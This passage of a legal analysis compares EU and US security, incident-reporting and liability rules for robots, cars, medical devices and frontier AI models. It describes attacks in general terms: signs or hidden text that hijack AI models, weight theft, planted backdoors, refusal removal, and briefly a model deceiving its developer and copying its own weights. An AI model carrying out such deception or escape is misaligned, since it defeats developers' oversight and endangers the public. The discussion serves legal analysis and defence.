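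Machinery that is also a product with digital elements has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act as well as the Machinery Regulation. Recital 53 of the Act says that meeting its requirements could make it easier to comply with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Regulation. But the manufacturer has to show that it does, for instance by following a standard that covers both. A robot with a well-protected login could still have an emergency stop that fails when someone floods the network with messages.

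### What moving machinery out of the AI Act changed

Under the original AI Act, a robot with a high-risk AI system would have had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and Article 15 of the Act. The Digital Omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. The Act's classification rule still determines which systems are high-risk, but Article 15 and the other main requirements don't apply directly.

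The Commission must add replacement requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including cybersecurity, and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament and Council of the EU require a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

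The change makes sense for manufacturers, who already know the machinery rules and the bodies that enforce them. It also needn't weaken protection, since section 1.2.1 applies more than a year and a half before Article 15 would have. But the result depends on how the Commission writes the new requirements. Article 15 lists kinds of attack, while the Machinery Regulation currently refers only to malicious attempts in general. If the Commission left the list out, manufacturers would still have to withstand foreseeable attacks but would have less guidance on which attacks to test for.

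Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with Article 15, but because of the move, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Unless the Commission includes a similar rule in the new requirements, a robot maker will have to show separately that its security measures satisfy the Machinery Regulation.

### Approval of vehicles

The procedure for cars is different. In Europe, a manufacturer must convince a government approval authority that a new model complies with UN Regulation No. 155, and can't simply declare that it does. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

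The manufacturer must first show that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning organized procedures for finding, assessing and managing risks from development until after production ends. The authority certifies this system for at most three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must then identify the critical parts, assess the risks to them, protect them in proportion to those risks and test whether the protection works. The authority or a technical service checks the documents and tests the vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report on them to the authority at least once a year.

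The regulation would cover a flaw like the one in Fiat Chrysler's radios. Its list of threats includes attacks through wireless connections, and the manufacturer would have to show that an intruder in the radio could not easily reach the brakes. The objection in *Certifying Ghosts* to a single assessment applies less here because the management system has to keep working after approval. However, yearly reporting is slow compared with the 24 hours allowed under the Cyber Resilience Act.

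Whether the regulation covers a misleading road sign is less certain. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a sign doesn't alter any component of the car, and a manufacturer could argue that reading signs correctly is a matter of driving performance rather than cybersecurity.

The regulation's list of threats weakens that argument. It includes false messages that appear to come from other vehicles or navigation satellites, and tampering with what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near it. Such attacks can deceive the car without breaking into its software, and an altered sign can deceive a camera in much the same way. The list doesn't mention signs, but manufacturers must also consider relevant threats that aren't on it. An authority would therefore have good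 grounds to ask how a car copes with altered signs, though the text doesn't clearly require it to.

### Review of medical devices in the United States

For medical devices, the clearest security duty in US law comes from section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. The manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the device. The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA broadly interprets the ability to connect, so a device with a USB port may qualify even if the hospital never connects it to the internet.

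The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also have procedures that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must release fixes for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and for critical ones as soon as possible. The FDA reissued its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* in June 2025 with a chapter on section 524B. The guidance recommends that manufacturers model likely threats and include the results of security tests.

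Section 524B doesn't mention AI or deceptive inputs, but its general wording could easily include them, since software that reads scans isn't secure if hidden text can make it miss a tumor. The FDA has moved toward that reading. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its January 2025 draft guidance, lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should consider. Guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks more questions from the agency and a slower review.

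The law covers only products that count as medical devices. A hospital that pastes scans into a general-purpose chatbot may be using a product that nobody has submitted to the FDA. The makers of the chatbots that recommended red ginseng to simulated patients probably had no duties under section 524B. The EU has a similar boundary. It excludes medical devices from the Cyber Resilience Act because its medical device regulations already contain IT security requirements, with specific guidance since December 2019.

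### One misleading sign under four laws

The same attack can have different legal consequences depending on the machine. In each row below, someone puts a misleading sign or label in view of a machine's camera, and the machine's AI model follows it. The hospital delivery robot appears twice because it is both a connected product and machinery. It would not normally be a medical device, so the last row uses a surgical robot.

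| Law | Machine | Duty before sale | Duty after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (fully applicable from 11 December 2027) | Delivery robot | Probably yes. The maker must assess the risk and reduce it appropriately. The Act names adversarial attacks only for high-risk AI. | Early warning within 24 hours if there is reliable evidence of malicious exploitation, then a fix or mitigation without delay |
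| Machinery Regulation (from 20 January 2027) | Delivery robot | Yes, if the attack is reasonably foreseeable and could create a hazard. The control system must withstand it. | Correct or recall the machine if it doesn't comply, and inform the authorities if it is dangerous |
| UN Regulation No. 155 (in force) | Car | Arguable. The list of threats includes deceived sensors but not altered signs. | If the sign counts as a cyberattack, respond to it and cover it in the yearly report |
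| Section 524B (in force) | Connected surgical robot | Probably yes, under the general duty to give reasonable assurance of security. Only guidance mentions deceptive inputs. | Follow the submitted plan, and fix critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible |

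## Security duties for developers of the most capable models

Security rules for robots, cars and medical devices deal with attacks on a machine near the person it might hurt. A powerful AI model can also contribute to injuring people who have never been near its developer's products. For example, someone could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on their own computers.

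### Why a stolen model can endanger the public

Developers train powerful models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter what users ask and what the model answers, and can close the account of someone who keeps asking how to make a weapon. The filters and account controls run on the developer's computers, so they don't affect a thief who runs a copy elsewhere. The tendency to refuse is in the weights, but anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove much of it. In their robot tests, Steinberg and Gal used a version of Qwen altered this way. The developer can't recall a stolen copy or send it a security update.

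An intruder who can change a model's weights could do harm without stealing them. He could plant a backdoor in a model that many chatbots and robots rely on, and the developer would unknowingly distribute it.

The theft of a model can endanger the public without hurting the developer's business. If a small group quietly used a stolen copy to develop a biological weapon, the developer might not lose any customers. Theft by a competitor who wants to sell a cheaper service, on the other hand, might cost the developer a fortune but harm no one else. The same security measures guard against both kinds of theft, so the developer's self-interest gives the public some protection, but probably less than the danger justifies.

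The danger a theft adds depends on what the stolen model can do and what is already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group has a 1% chance of making a working weapon with the best freely downloadable model and a 3% chance with the stolen one. The theft adds two percentage points. If the free model were just as helpful, the theft would add nothing, however much the company had spent on training. The added danger also disappears once someone publishes an equally capable model.

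There is less evidence for this danger than for attacks on robots. In the findings for the state's law, California's legislators wrote of a "concern" that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including from biological attacks and AI-enabled hacking, but they named no theft or injury. They based their case on a judgment about what models can do or will soon be able to do.

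### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about a year after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. The law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). Its main duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

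These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It must include their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The Act doesn't define "unreleased", but the word most naturally describes the weights. On that reading, the requirement covers the weights of a chatbot that millions of people use online, as long as its developer keeps them private.

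The Act doesn't specify how secure the weights must be, but a large developer has to comply with its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework that no employee can copy the weights alone, but one engineer can, it has broken the law even if nobody stole anything. A promise of "appropriate access controls" would be much harder to break, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. They may also redact details to protect their cybersecurity. This is sensible because a full description would help thieves, but the public is then less able to judge the framework.

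The reporting duty has a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this part of the definition, developers do not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

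If a thief copies a model in March and someone uses the copy in an attack that injures people in October, the developer may have known about the theft for seven months without having to tell the state. Even then, the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers that the theft led to the injuries, and the developer has no record of what people asked a copy running on someone else's computers.

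A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline doesn't solve the problem, because a theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. It could help after a first injury if more seemed likely. Developers must report three other kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Even before anyone was hurt, the last category might cover a model that tricked its developer and copied its own weights, but it would not cover an ordinary theft.

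Two other provisions reduce the gap slightly, though neither requires anyone to report a theft. The Act bars developers from publishing materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a developer whose weights were stolen could break the law by assuring the public that they were safe. The Act also protects employees responsible for managing these incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who knew of a theft might therefore be able to warn the attorney general without losing her job.

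Developers must report an incident involving model weights if it injures even one person. For example, a developer would have to file a report if an intruder altered a medical chatbot's model and this hurt one patient. The framework, however, only has to address catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

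The Act doesn't clearly cover prompt injection, which alters a model's behavior without changing its weights. A lawyer could argue that hijacking a robot counts as a "loss of control" of the model, but the Act doesn't define that phrase.

Most of the Act does not apply to smaller companies. A start-up that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. A thief would gain just as much from a start-up's model as from a large company's equally capable one.

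### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a better rule on stolen weights than the amended one. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the first version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026. The first version, which is on the New York State Senate's website, counted theft of a model's weights as a safety incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been injured.

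The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaced the earlier rule with California's definition. Developers benefit from having the same definition in both states, but New York gave up a chance to learn of a theft in time to act.

Much of the rest of New York's law also follows California's, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York requires a little more detail from large developers, who must describe "in detail" how they handle the security of unreleased weights. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could arguably use this power to require reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

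Illinois adds outside checks through SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act requires large developers to publish a framework from 1 January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the significant change, because earlier laws relied on documents that developers wrote themselves.

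The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. If the developer has committed to reviewing access rights every six months, for example, the auditor can ask for the records. A developer that commits to very little can pass the audit with weak security. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may reveal problems that a narrow check would miss, but the Act still sets no minimum level of protection.

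To keep the auditor independent, the Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. An auditor with access to unredacted security plans is also a new target for thieves, so the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

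### Article 55 and the EU's code of practice

The EU goes further by requiring actual protection. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data center that stores it. Unlike Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, Article 55 applies whatever the model is used for.

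The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

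Article 55 doesn't explain what "adequate" means, so much of the detail comes from the code. The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

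Signatories first have to decide which attackers their security should withstand. The minimum includes insiders and a criminal group or other non-state attacker with roughly these resources:

- the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months and up to €1 million for the operation
- substantial hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

A foreign intelligence service could have far more money and time than other attackers. The code's minimum list of threat actors doesn't name states, but signatories must also consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what their models can do. A developer whose model could help to build weapons would find it hard to justify ignoring states.

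The code then lists measures for protecting unreleased weights. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores them, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They check the backgrounds of people who might get access and look for tampering in training data. They can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

Because model weights are very large files, developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that store them. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a thief has broken into a server that can send out one gigabyte per second. Copying the weights takes about 17 minutes. If the developer limits the server's output to one megabyte per second, which is still enough to send text to thousands of users, the same theft takes nearly 12 days. This gives the security team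 time to notice the theft, though it doesn't prevent the break-in.

The code also requires developers to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of weights, within five days. Deaths and injuries have separate deadlines, so this one evidently applies even if no one is hurt. A developer might object that a theft needn't be reported unless it causes harm, because the code defers to the AI Act's definitions and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. That argument seems weak because the code mentions theft of weights by name, though guidance from the Commission would help.

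The table compares the four sets of rules. The European fine is for breaking the AI Act, since a voluntary code has no fines of its own. The Next Web gave the amount in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

| Rules | Thefts of weights that developers must report | Deadline | Deadline if an incident poses imminent danger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
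| California, SB 53 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
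| EU code of practice | Serious breaches, with or without injury | 5 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement | No separate deadline | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million American penalty would be 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. The American penalties are therefore unlikely to have much effect on a large developer's security budget, although a public lawsuit by an attorney general could damage its reputation.

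Article 55 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### A published plan or a minimum level of protection

The three American laws mostly require a plan before an incident and a report after someone has been hurt. Illinois adds a check on whether the developer follows its plan. Europe requires adequate protection, and the code comes close to setting a specific level of protection by describing the attackers a developer must be able to resist.

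The case for starting with plans is that legislators know less than developers about securing AI models and could easily require the wrong measures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as building the evidence for future regulation without freezing a technology of great scientific and economic value. Published plans also let outsiders compare companies and let developers change their defenses without waiting for a new law.

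This argument would be stronger if the laws required developers to report the right evidence. A state can't judge whether developers' security is good enough without knowing how often thieves get in, and the laws leave out nearly all thefts that have not yet caused an injury. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need to hear about critical incidents early enough to intervene before they become catastrophes. For stolen weights, that means hearing about the theft itself. Requiring a confidential report of every confirmed theft would place little burden on developers and would leave them free to decide how to run their security.

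As with binding security rules in general, one argument for a minimum level of security is that most of the people at risk are bystanders. A minimum also prevents a careless developer from gaining an advantage over a careful one. It is more practical to set one here than for defences against misleading road signs, because engineers already know how to encrypt files, restrict access and record who copies what. A regulator can test these precautions, though they may not keep out a determined state.

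A fixed security level can be set too low, so that developers may treat it as all they need to do, or too high, so that researchers may lose a lot of time getting access to their own models. An earlier sample framework from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called for at least the third security level on a scale from the think tank RAND, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Raising the required level as models become more dangerous is a reasonable compromise, although it depends on measuring the danger correctly.

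*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would have the state's new AI office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. This would keep technical details out of the statute while preventing a developer from satisfying the law with an empty plan.

### Models that anyone can download

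A duty to keep weights secret can't apply to a model whose developer has deliberately published them. The American laws and the European code avoid this conflict without banning open release. The American laws cover only the security of unreleased weights, and the European code's security commitment ends when the developer makes the weights public.

A developer may therefore have to protect a model's weights from theft until it releases them to everyone. The code addresses this by requiring signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and lists withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard. The American laws also require large developers to assess catastrophic risks and review their safeguards before deployment. For an open model, the decision to release matters more than security against theft, because the developer can't reverse it.

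Publishing a model has benefits. Researchers can examine it for weaknesses without asking its maker, and a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep working if the maker's cloud service fails. A rule requiring every capable model to stay secret would remove these benefits even where the model added no danger.

The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This follows from the argument about added danger, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. But a model could be worse than a free one at writing and programming and still be better at designing pathogens, and an overall score would not show the difference. The exemption makes sense only if the free model is at least as good at the tasks that could hurt people.

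## Strict liability for hacked products in the European Union

Security rules can make an attack less likely, but they don't compensate someone who has already been injured. In the EU, that person's best chance of compensation is often a claim against the product's maker. Makers have been strictly liable for defective products since a 1985 directive, which required the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

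In its 2020 report, the European Commission found this law poorly suited to hacking, because it was unclear how much safety people could expect when someone breached a product's cybersecurity, or whether the directive would adequately compensate them. Makers could also use the "later defect defence", under which they owed nothing if the defect did not exist when the product first went on sale. If researchers published a way to hack a two-year-old robot, its maker could argue that the robot had been as secure as anyone could expect when it left the factory, and that the danger arose afterwards.

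In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a partial remedy. If an operator broke a cybersecurity rule set by law, the burden of proof on fault and causation could shift to the operator. For example, if a hospital ignored a legal duty to secure its delivery robot and an intruder then drove the robot into a patient, the hospital would have to prove that its neglect did not cause the injury. This is sensible because the hospital, not the patient, has the robot's records. But the proposal only works where the law sets a specific cybersecurity rule, and in 2019 there were few such rules.

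The group also suggested strict liability, even without a defect, for AI devices that expose the public to serious risks, such as delivery robots and drones. The Commission asked for views on this and on whether to make insurance compulsory, as it is for car owners but not for makers of defective products.

### What counts as a product and as damage

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaced the EU's 1985 law. It covers software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a product needs an online service for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls that service, the service counts as a component. A robot maker can therefore be liable for a server that fails to check who is sending commands. The directive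 also covers chatbots on websites, which the Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out.

A patient's claim over a chatbot's bad advice is less certain. Under recital 13 of the new directive, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Austrian newspaper *Krone* was not defective because of a wrong health tip, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could compare its chatbot's advice on red ginseng to that tip. The patient's better argument is that the software is defective because it let an outsider's hidden text control the answer, but no court has yet decided this under the new directive.

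The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer project publishes a navigation program and a company builds it into a robot, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for the program's defects. This protects unpaid developers while still letting the victim claim compensation. The exclusion ends when the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a large company that publishes a model's weights for free, hoping to sell related services, because a court might see the release as part of its business.

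Anyone who suffers one of these kinds of damage can claim, including a visitor who never bought the product:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work.

Compensation covers the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. National law determines whether it also covers pain and suffering. The old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An invasion of privacy does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. If Daniel Swenson's family had lived in the EU and owned a vacuum covered by the new law, they would have needed more than proof that a stranger watched them through the camera, such as a doctor's confirmation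 that the episode had damaged their son's mental health.

### A hijacked home robot

Suppose a company starts selling a 40-kilogram home robot in March 2027, in a country that has put the directive into national law. The robot's software accepts commands from anyone who knows its serial number. Researchers publish the flaw in June. The company could send an update over the internet but doesn't. In October an intruder drives the robot into a resident at the top of the stairs, and she breaks her hip. Her medical bills and lost wages come to €80,000.

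She can sue the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the robot's importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU or, if neither exists, the company that stored and shipped the robot. A shop becomes liable only if no such company can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking. If another company supplied the faulty software as a component, she can claim the full amount from that company or the manufacturer, but she can't collect it twice.

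Next she has to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" and the foreseeable effect of other connected products. Recital 32 confirms that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, which answers the Commission's 2020 question about whether hacking belongs in the test. Her case is strong, since few people would expect strangers to be able to control a heavy machine in their home. A warning in the manual wouldn't protect the company from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

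Proof is likely to be the hardest part, because the records of who sent which command are probably on the company's servers. Under Article 9, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present the evidence in a way that a non-specialist can follow. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

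The directive then allows her to replace some of the proof with presumptions, each of which the company may rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
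| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The first presumption doesn't apply to logs a company never kept, because the company only has to disclose evidence it has. If EU or national law required the product to keep logs and it couldn't, that failure is grounds for presuming a defect under recital 46. Otherwise, a company may be better off in court if it records little.

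The second presumption resembles the expert group's idea, but applies to products and concerns defects instead of fault. It would help the resident more if her robot had gone on sale a year later, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act would have applied. Selling a robot without the required security updates would then probably have broken a rule meant to protect users' health. She could cite the General Product Safety Regulation, but it mainly requires products to be safe, so proving a breach would take much the same evidence as proving a defect. If her robot counts as machinery, she could rely on the Machinery Regulation's more specific rule about malicious attempts.

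Whether the robot had an "obvious malfunction" is also debatable. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The company could argue that its robot carried out a valid command and so did not malfunction. She could reply that a household machine knocking her down while she was living normally in her own home is about as obvious a malfunction as an exploding bottle.

Courts are supposed to rely mainly on similar cases when they decide which kinds of damage are typical of a defect. There are no confirmed injuries from attacks on AI systems to compare with, so the fourth presumption will be little help to the first victims. The fifth is more promising because the court may take into account the complexity of machine learning, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult.

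Suppose an expert examines the logs and estimates a 60% chance that the intruder used the published flaw and a 40% chance that he used a password stolen from another website. A court that normally requires a high degree of probability might reject the claim. Under the fifth presumption, the resident only has to show that the flaw is a likely cause. The directive gives no percentage, but 60% should be enough.

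### What the company can say in its defense

The later-defect defence fails here because the flaw was in the software from the first day. Even if the danger had arisen only in June, the new law wouldn't let the company use the defence. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer remains liable for a "lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" if this is within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates (recital 51), but if the company chooses not to write one, it must pay for injuries that result from the defect.

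Under the directive, a maker's responsibility could last beyond the support period under the Cyber Resilience Act. If a maker ends support after five years but can still reach its robots over the internet, it arguably still controls them. A court might decide that nobody can expect new fixes after a clearly announced end date, or that people can expect a heavy robot to stay safe for its whole expected life. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert, advises companies to document their support periods and the reasons for ending them. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, and ordinary updates don't restart that period, so someone injured by a robot in its twelfth year would normally get nothing under the directive.

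Another defense applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the company's own engineers knew doesn't matter. The company can't use this defense after June, because the flaw was public by then.

The company may also blame the intruder, but under Article 13(1), a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. Even if a court considered the intruder 90% to blame, the company would owe the resident the whole €80,000 and could try to recover money from the intruder. If liability were divided according to blame, the company would owe her only €8,000, and she would have to find the intruder to get the other €72,000. The 1985 directive already had this rule, but recital 55 of the new one gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example.

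A company has to pay for someone else's crime only if its product was defective, which makes the liability less unfair than it may seem. The company could also have prevented this attack more easily than the resident could. In the earlier example of a mass attack, the maker wouldn't spend £20,000 a year on a worthwhile measure because most of the harm fell on others. If victims could recover even half of the average yearly harm of £50,000, the maker would face £25,000 a year in claims and have a reason to buy the measure. This incentive depends on victims recognizing that an attack injured them and being willing to sue.

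One successful claim could help others, because recital 30 lets a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. A software flaw usually affects every robot running that version, so one attack could also lead to enough claims to bankrupt the company. If an attack caused 500 injuries like the resident's, the claims would total €40 million. The directive forbids any cap on liability but doesn't require insurance, so the last claimants might win in court and collect nothing. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases but aren't required to.

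### If the owner ignored an update

Now suppose the company did issue an update in July, and the resident, who owns the robot, dismissed the notice. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if her fault contributed to the injury. If it considered her half responsible, she would receive €40,000. Recital 55 refers to someone who "negligently failed to install updates", so the court should consider how the company presented the update. Ignoring five warnings that strangers could control the robot is more careless than missing a menu entry labeled "version 2.3".

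The result may differ if the injured person was a guest. The owner, not the guest, failed to install the update, and a third party's act doesn't normally reduce the company's liability. The company would cite recital 51, under which liability for missing security updates should not apply if the owner fails to install one. But that recital concerns defects that consist of a missing update, and this robot already had the flaw when it went on sale. The guest has the better argument, though a court might decide otherwise if the flaw became dangerous only later.

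### If a sign deceived the robot

Suppose instead that the software had no conventional flaw, but a visitor taped a printed sign to the wall, the robot's AI model treated it as an instruction, and the robot drove into the resident. An AI-specific vulnerability can also make a product defective. Recital 32 refers to the expectation that algorithms are designed to prevent hazardous behavior, and Article 13 applies to the visitor as it does to the intruder.

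The dispute would be about how much safety people are entitled to expect when no known defense reliably stops such attacks. The company could argue that every robot of this kind has the weakness. The resident would have a better argument about the machine as a whole if a simple obstacle sensor would have stopped it. She can argue that the public expects such a sensor on a heavy machine used indoors, however well its model reads signs. If the robot had one and the injury happened anyway, her claim would be much weaker.

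The defense based on scientific knowledge would probably fail, because it covers only defects that nobody could discover, and companies know about this weakness even though they can't eliminate it. Strict liability can therefore go further than Article 15 of the AI Act. A company might take every measure that Article 15 requires and still have to compensate someone if a court found that the remaining weakness made the robot less safe than people could expect.

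### If the robot reached the market earlier

The new law applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the old directive continued to cover products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the mistake in May.

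The relevant date is when someone first supplied the product for distribution or use in the EU, which may be well before a customer bought it. If a household bought a robot in February 2027 but it had reached a wholesaler the previous November, the 1985 rules would apply. The resident could still argue that the flaw existed from the start, and the intruder's part in the injury wouldn't reduce the company's liability. But she would have no special right to disclosure and none of the new presumptions, and the company could argue that the robot met the expectations of 2026. If the danger had arisen only after sale, the company could use the later defect defence even if it had not supplied an update.

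The new law may cover some products sold before the cutoff date, because a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification came through a software update or the AI's own continued learning. If an update in 2028 added software that let an old robot lift people with its arms, and so created a new hazard, the new law would arguably cover the robot. An ordinary security patch wouldn't make a product new, so most robots already in homes will stay under the old rules. These robots are also the most likely to have outdated software.

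### Transposition in the member states

A directive needs national legislation before an injured person can rely on it against a company. The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass that legislation, and as of early December many seem likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

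Germany is now ready too. The Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Sweden will be slightly late. In November, its parliament's civil affairs committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026), and the final vote was due on 25 November. In Austria, Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

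If the resident's country had not yet passed a law implementing the directive, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they couldn't rewrite it. She might have to seek compensation for her broken hip by suing the state over its delay, which is a slow process.

The directive is meant to harmonize national laws, but they will still differ in ways that matter for hacked products. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that nine countries were keeping the defense for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft left it out. A Finnish claimant could therefore win even if nobody could have known of the flaw. Denmark's draft makes distributors liable unless they show that they weren't negligent. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden describe the "excessive difficulties" condition in less demanding terms, which would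 make the fifth presumption easier to use. The directive doesn't expressly allow that variation, so a court may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

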